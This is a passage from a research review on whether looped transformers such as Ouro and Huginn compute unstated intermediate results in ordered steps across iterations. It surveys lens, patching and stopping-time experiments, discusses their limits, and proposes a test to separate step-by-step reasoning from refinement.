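Ouro is a better test of the step-by-step view, because it solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. Shalev Merin reports that the smaller Ouro, answering directly, solved 6.5%, 20.0%, 22.5% and 23.0% of 200 GSM8K problems after iterations 1 to 4. Most of the gain comes at iteration 2. Ouro's score also jumps at iteration 2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, so the gain isn't specific to arithmetic.

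Shalev Merin looked directly for an intermediate result using word problems of the form a + b − c. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Ouro writes only the answer, 47, so the intermediate result, 60, never appears in the text. Later problems came in pairs that differed in one phrase. In one version a character received b items, so the intermediate result was a + b. In the other, someone took b items away, so it was a − b. If Ouro computes the intermediate result, its states should encode the sum in the first version and the difference in the second.

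They did, but barely. The table shows how much of the variation between states each quantity explained at the answer's first digit, after Shalev Merin removed the effects of the three input numbers and the answer.

| | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that need a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Problems that need a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Before the answer started, the same test gave no clear result. Even the faint signal at the first digit may be a by-product of the answer, since 47 and 13 determine 60. Replacing the part of the state that encodes a + b changed the next digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part. Replacing the part that encodes the answer changed that digit in 91%.

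The intermediate result could therefore be read only once the answer had begun, and it had at most a slight effect. The smaller Ouro may combine all three numbers within the 24 layers of a single iteration. On short arithmetic, the evidence from both models favors refinement over step-by-step computation, but mainly because nobody has found the steps.

### The country shaped like a boot

Riddles provide better evidence of intermediate results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* includes a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The word "Italy" isn't in the prompt, so if it appears in the state, the model must have worked it out.

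The researchers read the state with a Jacobian lens, which suits middle layers better than the logit lens because it estimates how a state affects later ones. For a state h_v at layer v and a later state h_t, the lens is the matrix

J_v = the average of ∂h_t/∂h_v

over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Each entry gives the average change in one number of the later state when one number of the current state changes slightly. Multiplying h_v by this matrix estimates what it contributes to the later state, and the output layer then turns the result into words.

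In the larger Ouro, the middle layers of iteration 1 gave only words for the literal boot, such as "footwear" and "shoe". In iteration 2 they gave "Italy", which remained readable in iterations 3 and 4.

In a second version, the question was which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. The number of places in the run (combinations of layer and word position) where the concept "Italy" was active rose from 177 to 390 over the iterations. The count for "euro", a plausible wrong answer, peaked at 259 in iteration 2 and then fell to 188. Huginn answered with the euro, and words related to Italy took up only 5 places in its whole run.

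This fits the step-by-step view better than anything in the arithmetic tests. Italy, an intermediate result that the text never mentions, appears one iteration after the literal meaning of "boot", and the model that lacks it gets the answer wrong. This is only one riddle, though, and the reported counts cover Italy and the euro but not the lira, so we can't tell whether the answer came after the intermediate result. The falling count for "euro" also looks like the model dropping a draft answer, so one state may hold an intermediate result and competing draft answers at the same time.

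### Building the same content again

In Ouro, Italy doesn't seem to pass from iteration 2 to iteration 3, as it should if iteration 2 computes it and iteration 3 uses it. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to carry the state forward from the middle layers of iteration 2. They could still recover Italy at the end of iteration 2 but not in the middle layers of iteration 3, although reading those layers directly did find it. They conclude that each iteration converts its results into a form the output layer can read, and that the next iteration rebuilds the concept.

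Edits to the state support this account. In 192 trials, the researchers replaced one concept in the state with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, when a question asks for a capital, replacing France with Japan in the state should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo. Each edit to Huginn covered a short stretch of iterations where the lens still worked.

| Where the researchers made the edit | Answers that changed to match |
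|---|---|
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 73 of 192 (38%) |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 40 of 192 (21%) |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 48 of 192 (25%) |
| Huginn, last three stretches | 25 of 192 (13%) |
| Huginn, last stretch only | 25 of 192 (13%) |
| Huginn, second-to-last stretch only | 5 of 192 (3%) |

In Ouro, later iterations often undid an edit to iteration 2. When that edit failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of iteration 2 but fell to 44th by the end of iteration 4, while the original answer returned to first place. An edit to iteration 4 alone failed because the original answer was already well established by then.

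Removing a single concept from iteration 2 left all 42 of Ouro's correct answers unchanged, but removing the ten concepts that best described each state left only 6 of the 42 unchanged. Removing ten random concepts from all the later iterations left 37 unchanged. So the later iterations depend on the state they receive from iteration 2, although they can compensate for the loss of one concept.

In Huginn, by contrast, "Tokyo" became the top reading by iteration 2 or 3 on a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, and it remained readable through all 16 iterations. Each lens worked only for the one or two iterations before the point it was fitted to, and edits had a similarly short reach (last two rows of the table). Huginn also depends on receiving the prompt again at every iteration, as the previous section described. The researchers therefore describe its state as continuously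 recomputed from the prompt, with a memory of about two iterations.

These results are evidence against either model reasoning in a long chain of steps, because Ouro seems to go over the whole question again in each iteration and Huginn keeps bringing back the same content. This resembles refinement, except that the models refine unstated intermediate results as well as the answer. The Huginn figures are less reliable, because Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 underlying questions correctly without any edit.

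### Can the models put this content into words?

The same study tested whether a model can report what its state contains. In the first test, the model had worked out a concept and was about to name it when the researchers swapped in another. The new concept was then among the model's five most probable next words in 124 of 126 cases for Huginn (98%) and 106 of 133 for Ouro (80%), compared with 69% for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters.

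In a second, harder test, the researchers added a concept unrelated to what the model was computing and checked whether the model could name it. In Ouro, the added concept became the top answer 31% of the time. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 words, although the strongest additions improved their median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Qwen couldn't name the added concepts either.

The researchers link Ouro's success to its training, in which the output layer makes a prediction after every iteration. That is plausible, but Ouro and Huginn also differ in block size, input injection and training data, and the study tested only one model of each kind. The 98% in the first test is weaker evidence about intermediate results than it suggests, because the test concerns a concept the model was about to output, and the model may never output an intermediate step such as Italy. Asking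 Huginn what it is working on would probably miss such a step.

### Finding the box before the colour

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested the order of two steps more directly in both Ouro models. Their prompts list four people, four boxes and four colours, with lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". The question is which colour is in Bob's box, so the intermediate result is box D.

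After iteration 1, both models could nearly always identify Bob's box or the colour in box D. But the smaller Ouro chose the right colour for Bob's box only 58% of the time, and the larger Ouro 65%. By iteration 3, these figures had risen to 94% and 99.5%. Looping therefore helps specifically with combining the two facts.

Mu and Wang then tested what iteration 3 has that iteration 1 lacks. In attention, each position has a query, a vector that determines which parts of the earlier text it draws on. They copied the queries at the last position of the prompt from iteration 3 into iteration 1, for every layer and attention head, and left the earlier positions unchanged. Among questions that a model got wrong after iteration 1 and right after iteration 3, the copied queries corrected 90% in the smaller Ouro and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about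 the rate expected from guessing among four colours.

The later queries might have contained either the finished answer or an instruction to look in box D. To tell these apart, the researchers moved queries between two scenes. Suppose Bob has box D in the first scene, and it contains blue. In the second scene he has box A, and box D contains red. If the queries from the first scene hold the answer, the model should output blue in the second. If they hold the instruction to look in box D, it should output red. The table shows which colour each model gave when the researchers put the queries into iteration 1.

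| Colour chosen in the second scene | Smaller Ouro | Larger Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| The colour there of the first scene's box (red) | 45% | 48% |
| The first scene's answer (blue) | 13% | 8% |
| The second scene's own answer | 16% | 9% |
| The colour on the line where the first answer stood | 26% | 35% |

The most common result is the one expected if the model reasons in steps. By iteration 3, the model has often identified the box and uses it to look up a colour. This is the clearest sign of ordered computation in a loop trained on ordinary text. It goes beyond showing that the intermediate result can be read out, because that result directs the next lookup.

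This experiment has several limitations. Iteration 1 already gets more than half of these questions right, so a single iteration can often do both steps. The larger model seems to partly store a line's position in the list rather than which box it described. In the smaller model, iteration 1 never produced a colour, so the fix only changed which of the four colours ranked highest. The experiment doesn't show in which iteration the model identifies the box.

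The effect mostly faded on natural text. Mu and Wang used two-step questions from two public collections, together with the passages needed to answer them. Later queries fixed 34% of the larger Ouro's early mistakes, compared with 19% for queries from another question. In the smaller Ouro, the figures were 7% and 6%. When they moved queries between natural questions, the larger Ouro followed the first question's intermediate result 27.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for queries from an unrelated question.

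Stepping therefore has good support on short made-up scenes but hasn't been confirmed on natural questions. The scenes state each fact in one line of a fixed form, so they resemble the node puzzle more than ordinary prose.

Intermediate results can also appear out of order when ordinary models answer natural questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer to a multi-step question often became readable in the same layer as the intermediate answers, or an earlier one. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer did at the question's subject. If ordinary transformers can reach answers without a readable order, looped models trained on the same kind of text may do so too.

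### When Huginn's leading answer changes

Intermediate answers are easier to see on multiple-choice questions. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave Huginn 260 questions with four options and recorded the probability of each option after each of 30 iterations. They ran each question with 25 orderings of the options to cancel out any preference for a position. The probabilities usually started roughly even, then one option pulled ahead, and sometimes another overtook it. For example, when asked what starfish are, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm".

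Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three iterations in a row and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, as with "fish".

They call this search and backtracking, and say that reversals improve accuracy by 34%. The evidence doesn't go that far:

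- The accuracy gain is a correlation. Huginn was more accurate on questions where it reversed, but those questions may differ in other ways. A direct test would compare the final answers with the ones Huginn would have given before the reversal.
- Only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, so Huginn switched to a correct option in roughly one question in six.
- The breakdown of abandoned options lists only wrong ones and adds up to 100%. Either Huginn never gave up a correct answer, or the breakdown leaves those cases out.
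- The abstract says that replacing the wrong options with implausible ones shortened exploration by 54%. The paper's own measurement is that the hard version took 54% more iterations than the easy one, which makes the easy version about 35% shorter.

The changes in the leading option look real, and they are what we would expect from refinement. An early preference for "fish" is a poor first guess rather than a step toward "echinoderm". Cui and Ye tracked only the four options, so their results don't show whether Huginn worked through an intermediate result before changing its answer.

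### Models that learn from worked steps

The order is much easier to find in models trained on worked steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, two methods for training models to reason in continuous thoughts. Coconut replaces the written steps in its training examples with these thoughts in stages. CODI trains a model that uses these thoughts to match the internal states of a copy that writes out its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied both methods to two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, and gave each resulting model six thoughts per question.

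The researchers first checked whether the models needed the thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, stopping the thoughts early or removing them almost never changed the answer. This agrees with the ProsQA results described earlier and means there is little point in looking for steps in those thoughts. On school-level maths problems the thoughts did matter, so the researchers looked for steps there.

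In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the task is to find her total time. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. Decoding one Coconut model's thoughts with the output layer gave 30, then 40, then 70, with some unrelated tokens in between.

To check this on many problems, the researchers wrote a program that starts from the final answer and works backwards. For each step of a known solution, it looks for the step's inputs among the ten most probable tokens of earlier thoughts. For problems that the models answered correctly, it found a complete solution this often:

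| Model | Inputs must appear in the thoughts | Numbers from the question also count as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 65% | 93% |
| The other three models | 8% to 17% | 65% to 71% |

To check for chance matches, the researchers also had the program look for solutions to other problems, which it found in only 2% to 8% of cases. When the models answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. The large gap between the two columns suggests that most of the models store the result of each step but not the numbers that went into it.

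A second method doesn't need a known solution. It proposes a calculation for each thought, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the decoded result changes as the calculation predicts. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, this produced a checked solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to match the prediction at each step, and 67% when all three had to. It succeeded much less often on wrong answers.

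These results favour the step-by-step view on arithmetic, but the researchers point out that finding the steps doesn't prove that the models use them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found a similar but less orderly pattern in a small three-layer CODI model. On a two-step calculation, the intermediate value was readable in all six thoughts, so the model seemed to keep the value throughout rather than represent it at only one step. Training for latent reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a procedure. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared three variants on multi-step problems, and only one showed strong signs of a repeated step.

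Looped models can learn the same kind of order if their training data consist of chains. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, studied looped models that another group had trained on made-up facts. A prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and the model must recall the facts from its weights, as a real language model recalls the capital of Canada. Although training gave feedback only on the last entity, probes detected the intermediate entities in chain order as the iterations went on.

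To test whether the model used these intermediate results, the researchers replaced the part of the state that encoded the current entity with the same part from another chain that had the same relations left to follow. The later entities and the final answer then tended to follow the other chain. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. So intermediate results can appear in order, and direct the later steps, even when the model has to recall each fact instead of reading it from the prompt.

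All of these models trained on multi-step problems, and Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the models' readable steps may come from that training. They also warn that the same methods may work less well on models that learn to reason internally during pretraining, as Huginn and Ouro did.

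## Could current tests find steps if they were there?

Researchers have looked for ordered steps in Huginn and Ouro and found few. This is stronger evidence against the step-by-step view if their tests usually find steps in models that have them. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a model works in steps, and a test never reports steps that aren't there. If the test finds steps in 90% of the models that have them, a negative result should lower the estimate to 9%. If it finds them in only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

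Nobody knows how often current tests miss steps in loops trained on text, because no such loop is known for certain to work in steps. Even on the node puzzle, a test may have missed some. In one run by Sesodia and colleagues, the model answered correctly, but the probe couldn't read most of the nodes on the path. Either the model didn't use those nodes or the probe missed them.

### Why a settled loop hides its earlier work

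Some tests can't detect early steps even in principle. Zhang and colleagues prove this for any loop that reaches a fixed point, and the proof needs little more than the definition. Keep the prompt the same throughout, so that one iteration is h(t+1) = F(h(t)). Suppose the state reaches h* after iteration s, where F(h*) = h*. Then

h(s+1) = F(h(s)) = F(h*) = h*
h(s+2) = F(h(s+1)) = F(h*) = h*

and so on until the last iteration, T. This fixes the result of three common tests:

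- **Skipping an iteration.** If a researcher leaves out an iteration after s, the next one still receives h* and still returns h*, so the output doesn't change.
- **Comparing successive iterations.** The states are identical, so the attention patterns are too.
- **Comparing the block's local effect.** The Jacobian, which describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input, is F′(h*) every time.

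None of these results depends on any state before iteration s. In the node puzzle, one model might go from node 3 through 11, 6 and 2 to 9, while another might go straight from 3 to 9. All three tests would give the same results for both models from iteration 4 onwards.

Skipping an iteration earlier in the run is also a weak test. If the loop has no marker for the current iteration, every iteration applies the same F, so skipping any one of them gives h(T−1), the state that a run one iteration shorter would reach. If a task needs four hops and the model has eight iterations, the model can skip the second and still finish the walk.

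Real states rarely stop moving completely, but the argument survives small movements. If no iteration after s moves the state by more than ε, then leaving out k of them gives

‖h(T) − h(T−k)‖ ≤ kε

The proof matters most for Huginn, whose states settle on nearly every token. If Huginn's late iterations are redundant and their attention patterns look alike, that is evidence against steps late in the run, but not in the first few iterations. The proof can't be used to defend the step-by-step view of the smaller Ouro, because few of its tokens settle.

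### Sixty-four models that looked alike

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether this happens in trained models. They trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks: tracking whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones, and adding 1 to a binary number. The models differed in whether they had input injection and position markers, how many iterations they ran, and their random seed.

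All 64 models got every sequence right at the lengths they had trained on, but their scores on longer sequences ranged from 0% to 100%. Even copies of a single design that differed only in their random seed ranged from 10% to 95%. Apparently, only some of the models had learned a rule that extends to longer inputs.

The standard tests could not tell the models apart. Skipping one iteration left every solved example correct in all 50 models that had enough solved examples to test. The block's local effects were similar between successive iterations, with scores of 0.85 to 0.99. The similarity of successive states and of attention patterns varied more, but no measure correlated above 0.32 with performance on longer sequences.

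This demonstration shows that the tests miss large differences in what models have learned. It doesn't show that they missed steps in particular models, because performance on longer sequences is only a stand-in for working in steps. In three later groups of 16 models, the researchers compared a measure of the same kind, the similarity of successive states, with one taken early in the run. The early measure was how far the solved part of the sequence had advanced within the training budget. Its correlations with later generalization were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58, while those for similarity were −0.02, −0.77 and 0.01. The −0.77 came from the task with 60 shuffles, where runs either learned the task or failed completely, so similarity can detect a gross failure.

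### Timing the answer

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose is to record when each output stops changing. Let y_i(t) be the answer that the output layer gives at position i after iteration t. For a sequence of length n, the stopping time is

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that y_i(t) = y_i(T) for every t ≥ k

They compute this only for inputs that the model solves, and then look at how the largest stopping time grows with n. These are invented values for three kinds of model:

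| Kind of computation | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut or pure refinement | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Combining pairs, then pairs of pairs | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| One position per iteration | 8 | 16 | 32 |

To check the measure, the researchers forced a model to work in order by revealing one more symbol at each iteration. The stopping time then grew by exactly one iteration per symbol. However, the stopping time shows only when the readable answer became final, which may be later than when the model worked it out. The researchers therefore interpret it as evidence of a mechanism only where patching confirms it, as patching did for the moving frontier described earlier.

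They left Huginn and Ouro to future work, partly because tokenization and answer formats differ. Olszowiec and colleagues have since measured essentially the same quantity on text, as the iteration at which each token becomes final. Their results have no equivalent of n, though. A longer prompt doesn't necessarily require more steps, and neither does a harder maths problem if the model writes out its solution. Each written line completes some of the serial work, so the next token may need only one short operation.

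A better version would use questions that need one, two, three or four dependent lookups, forbid written working, and plot the stopping time against the number of lookups. A rising line would be evidence that the steps are spread over iterations. A flat line would be harder to interpret, because Ouro's block may be deep enough to do several lookups in the first iteration. Ouro also has only four iterations, too few to distinguish the second row of the table from the third. Huginn has more iterations, but it answers fewer of these questions correctly.

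The result would also depend on training. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions. For some models, the training loss used fixed weights on the prediction error after each iteration. For others, a learned exit gate set those weights, as in Ouro. With fixed weights, the states contained useful signals of when to stop, which reflected how hard the expression was. Gate training often produced less useful states, and fitting a new gate afterwards didn't fix this. An early stopping time in Ouro may therefore partly reflect the loss its developers chose.

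Checking whether the state has settled cannot replace checking whether the answer has. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) ran a loop trained with exactly two iterations for more than two. The direction of the state converged, but the prediction error grew. Whether the state had settled was a usable guide to whether the output was stable only in models trained with varying numbers of iterations.

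### An average can hide steps

Averaging over tokens can make both accuracy and update size look smoother than they are for any one token. In this invented example, every token goes through a fixed number of iterations and has no usable answer until the last one.

| Share of tokens | Iterations needed | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | right | right | right | right |
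| 15% | 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5% | 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Average accuracy** | | **80%** | **95%** | **95%** | **100%** |

No token's draft improved, even though the bottom row looks like a good first draft that later iterations polish. The real figures are similar. In the smaller Ouro's MATH answers, 82% of tokens were final after iteration 1 and 90% by iteration 3. Those figures could come from gradual refinement of every token or from a small group of tokens that need several steps.

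Separating the tokens by stopping time would help. For the 5% group, a researcher could track the probability of the right word through all four iterations. It should rise steadily from the start if the model is refining its prediction, but stay low and then jump if the model works on something else first. A jump alone wouldn't prove that the model reasons in steps, because a slow change in the state can also produce a sudden change in the leading word. It would show which tokens are worth a closer look, and these are a small minority that barely affects an average.

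### What the lenses can miss

The logit lens works best at the ends of iterations, where training applied the output layer to the state. In the larger Ouro, the lens's top word after iteration 3 matches the model's final one for 92% of tokens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found a match of only 71% nearly a full iteration later, one layer before the end of iteration 4.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) found the same unevenness within iterations. It measured the distance between each layer's prediction and the final prediction on a scale from 0 to 1 bit. Within an iteration, this distance rose to between 0.57 and 0.84 on average, and it was as erratic in the last iteration as in the first. Using states from the middle of an iteration to guide the model's answers lowered its score on a set of science questions by up to 25 percentage points.

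This biases the search for steps. If Ouro identifies Canada in the middle of an iteration, the logit lens will probably miss it when applied at the end, because by then training has pushed the state towards a prediction of the next word, perhaps "Ottawa". Someone who reads only the ends of iterations will tend to find draft answers whether or not the model worked through steps in between.

The bias may also explain some of the early agreement with the final answer. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that most tokens in looped models had nearly their final prediction by the end of the first iteration, much earlier than in an ordinary model. It attributes this to every iteration ending with the layers that feed the output. The same feature makes the logit lens suit looped models.

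The Jacobian lens reaches further into the middle layers, but it averages a state's effect over many prompts, so opposite effects cancel. If raising one number in the state raises a later number by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average is 0. The lens then shows no effect, although the number matters on every prompt.

In practice, this limits how far the lens reaches. A lens aimed at Ouro's last layer gave mostly punctuation for iterations 1 to 3, while lenses aimed at the end of each iteration found meaningful words from iteration 2 onward. In Huginn, each lens reaches back only about two iterations, so with lenses aimed at only four points in the run, the number of concepts seemed to grow as the iterations went on. With a lens for every iteration, the number stayed roughly level through most of the loop, so the apparent growth came from the spacing of the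 lenses.

The most serious limit on finding steps is that the Jacobian lens measures how much a state affects the upcoming prediction, so it detects almost nothing of what a model is storing for later. An intermediate result may have no effect on the prediction between the iteration that computes it and the one that uses it. When models had to hold lists of 20 words in mind, the lens recovered an average of 2.4 words from Ouro and 1.8 from Huginn. Another way of reading the same states roughly doubled both figures, so the lens's figures reflect its own limits more than the models' memory.

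### Agreement with a wrong answer

Many tests measure how early an iteration's answer matches the model's final answer. Luo and Yu compared this agreement with correctness on 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using Huginn with 32 iterations.

After iteration 24, Huginn's leading option already matched its final answer on 120 questions, but that answer was wrong on 77 of them. A monitor that took this agreement as a sign of completed reasoning would have counted all 77 as finished.

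Changes of answer are just as hard to interpret. Between iteration 4 and the end, Huginn corrected 24 wrong answers, changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another 30 times. On a set of science questions, it changed its answer 101 times over the same iterations, correcting 23 answers and spoiling 27, which left it with four fewer right answers. It finished with 27 of 128 right, no better than guessing among four options.

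When a model is guessing, there is no correct chain of steps for a test to find, so these questions can't show whether Huginn reasons in steps when it succeeds. Tests for steps should use only questions that a model answers correctly, and enough of them that lucky guesses don't dominate. Some of the negative results on Huginn, such as the one on short sums, don't meet this standard.

### Readable steps that do no work

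Besides missing steps, a test can find steps that play no part in the answer, as Aswal and colleagues found in models that reason in continuous thoughts. Their fixed-token control had matched Coconut's signs of parallel search. On maths word problems, its states also decoded to correct intermediate results more often than those of CODI, the method that earlier work had credited with a readable scratchpad. Yet the control solved only 26% of the problems, while CODI solved 42%.

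They also trained a version of Coconut with its training stages partly shuffled. Its thoughts showed some of the same step-like pattern on maths problems, but removing the thoughts raised its accuracy from 31% to 39%.

The researchers recommend testing whether a state affects the answer before studying what the influential part of it contains. To test for an effect, they ran each model on a different question and restored its states from the original question, one part at a time. On the logic puzzles, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing of the original answer, while restoring the states for the question did. On the maths problems, restoring all the thoughts together recovered the original answer better than restoring any other part in Coconut and CODI.

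A causal effect is not conclusive evidence of steps either. On the logic puzzles, removing the most influential directions in the thoughts did not reduce accuracy, but amplifying them many times over changed more answers than amplifying random directions. So a model may respond to edits to a part of its state that it doesn't normally need. The study covers small models with six thoughts per question, and none is a looped language model.

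Tests of looped models also need a matched control. Ouro's state contained "Italy" on the riddle about the boot-shaped country, but so did the middle layers of Qwen, which has no loop. The appearance of "Italy" therefore can't be credited to looping. Evidence that "Italy" appears at a predictable iteration and that a later iteration uses it would support step alignment.

### An experiment that could separate the views

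Such evidence would have to come from text questions with known intermediate facts. Take the prompt "One country has a maple leaf on its flag. Its capital is" and a second prompt with "cedar tree" in place of "maple leaf", which points to Lebanon and its capital, Beirut. A researcher could make two edits to the first run:

- **Change the clue.** Replace the vectors for "maple leaf" with those for "cedar tree" from the second prompt.
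- **Change the country.** Replace the vector for "flag", where the model could store the country, with the model's own representation of Lebanon.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used the second kind of edit in ordinary transformers. It took each entity's representation from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the entity's name. In one model whose answers still relied on outdated facts, inserting the right entity raised accuracy on two-step questions from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting an unrelated entity gave an accuracy of at most 20%. The neutral sentence matters because a vector from the cedar prompt might contain only the clue, from which the model could still work out Lebanon. The question about the capital comes after "flag", so the vector there can't yet contain the finished answer to it.

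The researcher would make each edit after iteration 1, then after iteration 2 in a fresh run, and so on. Each edit would have to stay in place for the rest of the run, because Ouro tends to rebuild what an edit removes. In Huginn, the clue would also have to change in the prompt, which the model receives again at every iteration. The table gives the latest point at which each edit should still turn "Ottawa" into "Beirut" in a model with four iterations.

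| What the loop does | Changing the clue | Changing the country |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the country in iteration 2 and the capital in iteration 3 | after iteration 1 | after iteration 2 |
| Works in steps, but on no fixed schedule | varies by question | later than the clue, by a varying amount |
| Works through the whole question again every time | after iteration 3 | after iteration 3 |
| Finishes in iteration 1 | never | never |

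The first two rows describe steps spread over several iterations, but only the first describes a schedule that an observer could use on new questions. The third row is the result we would expect from refinement. Real experiments would give success rates rather than clean cut-offs, because late edits are less likely to change an answer that is already well established. Questions with three lookups would add a third edit, making a pattern less likely to appear by chance.

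The method would first need to succeed on a model that works in steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) trained looped models from scratch to combine stored facts. These models are good candidates because running more iterations let them handle longer chains of facts than they had trained on. If the edits revealed no order in these models, a negative result on Huginn or Ouro would mean little.

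In the nearest existing experiment, Mu and Wang moved attention queries between Ouro's iterations and found order on made-up scenes but little on natural questions. The main obstacle is that current open models often get such natural questions wrong. On one set of two-step questions in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the larger Ouro got 48% right and Huginn 28%. Keeping only the correct answers would favour famous pairs such as the maple leaf and Ottawa, which a model may link without identifying Canada.

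Extra training can make a looped model more reliable, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* lightly fine-tuned the larger Ouro to follow a letter as people pass it from one to another, then trained a small linear layer to steer it through longer chains. Without the steering, the model got none of 256 eight-step questions right. Copying in the steered run's attention patterns for 16 heads, at iteration 4 only, raised this to 248, while patterns from the wrong iteration left it at zero. This shows that an edit to a single iteration can have a precise effect in a language model of this size. But fine-tuning on chains could itself have taught the model to work in steps, so the experiment needs to be run on a looped model that answers such questions reliably after ordinary pretraining.

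## Do block size, iteration count and training explain the difference?

Looped models trained on puzzles repeat a small block many times, whereas most recent looped language models repeat a large block a few times. The two kinds also learn from different training signals. The lack of steps in the text-trained models could therefore come from the text or from how the models are built and trained.

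Three more designs trained on text help with the comparison. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, loop the middle third of a model's layers and draw the number of iterations at random during training. Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, describes a three-billion-parameter model that runs its whole stack of layers twice. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, introduce Loopie, which runs each layer twice before moving to the next.

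| Model | Layers in the repeated block | Iterations | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node puzzle | 4 (other versions: 2 or 8) | 8 (other versions: 16 or 4) | the last node on a path |
| Graph walk | 2 | 8 | the node eight steps along |
| Adding lists of numbers | 1 | 12 | the sum |
| Huginn | 4 | random, 32 on average | the next token, scored after the last iteration |
| Parcae | the middle third of the model | random | the next token, scored after the last iteration |
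| Ouro | 24 or 48 | 4 | the next token, scored after every iteration |
| Nanbeige | 22 | 2 | the next token |
| Loopie | 1, for each of 27 layers in turn | 2 | the next token |

### Many steps can fit inside one iteration

In the node puzzle run described earlier, the answer to a four-hop question became readable at layer 16, an average of four layers per hop. At that rate, one iteration has room for six hops in the smaller Ouro, twelve in the larger Ouro and five in Nanbeige. These figures are rough, since recalling a fact may take more layers than following an arrow. But Ouro could easily finish a question with three lookups by the end of its first iteration, especially as each iteration goes through all the stages of an ordinary transformer.

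Such a model would have k(1) = 3. It would still satisfy the definition of step alignment, but the state after iteration 1 would hold only the third step, so an observer would learn nothing from it about the first two.

The number of iterations also limits how many states there are to read. Huginn at 32 iterations has 31 states before the final one, Ouro has three and Nanbeige has one. Loopie has none in this sense, because it never finishes one pass through the model and then begins another. The state after any of its layers is a middle state of a 54-layer computation.

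A large block also weakens the reason to expect reusable steps. A looped model can learn a skill once and reuse it in each iteration if the skill takes up about one block. But if a 24-layer block does six lookups, each lookup uses different layers with different weights, so the model has to learn the skill six times, as an ordinary transformer would. Weight sharing would then favour repeating the whole six-lookup computation, which looks more like refinement than the next step of a chain.

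### Huginn has a small block and still shows little order

Block size doesn't fully explain why the puzzle models show clear steps, because a small block is not enough to produce them. Huginn has only four looped layers and runs for plenty of iterations. It settles more slowly than Ouro, but the tests described earlier found little sign of ordered steps in it.

This is only a moderately good test, because Huginn is weak at the tasks where steps would be visible and was trained differently from the puzzle models. Sesodia and colleagues trained each puzzle model with a fixed number of iterations, so the model could leave the answer until the last one. Huginn was trained with a random number of iterations, so a chain of steps spread over 30 iterations would be half finished whenever the number drawn was 15, and the loss would penalise it. Huginn's weight updates also reflected at most the last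 eight iterations, so they gave no direct signal about how earlier iterations should prepare for later ones. Both choices probably discourage long chains, regardless of the training data.

### Why large models loop only a few times

Looping doesn't save computation, which is usually what limits a large training run. Gao and colleagues use the standard approximation that the cost of training on one token is proportional to

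L × D² × R

where L is the number of stored layers, D is the width of the state and R is the number of iterations. Doubling R doubles the cost, and the same money could have paid for more layers, a wider state or more training text.

They therefore compare looped models with the ordinary models that developers could have trained instead. By their count, Ouro (2.6 billion parameters, four iterations) should compete with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn (3.5 billion parameters, 32 iterations) with one of 112 billion. The figure for Huginn is too high because only four of its eight layers loop. Huginn applies its layers 132 times in total, which is 16.5 times the eight layers it stores, so the equivalent is roughly 58 billion parameters. That is still a very demanding comparison for a model of Huginn's ability.

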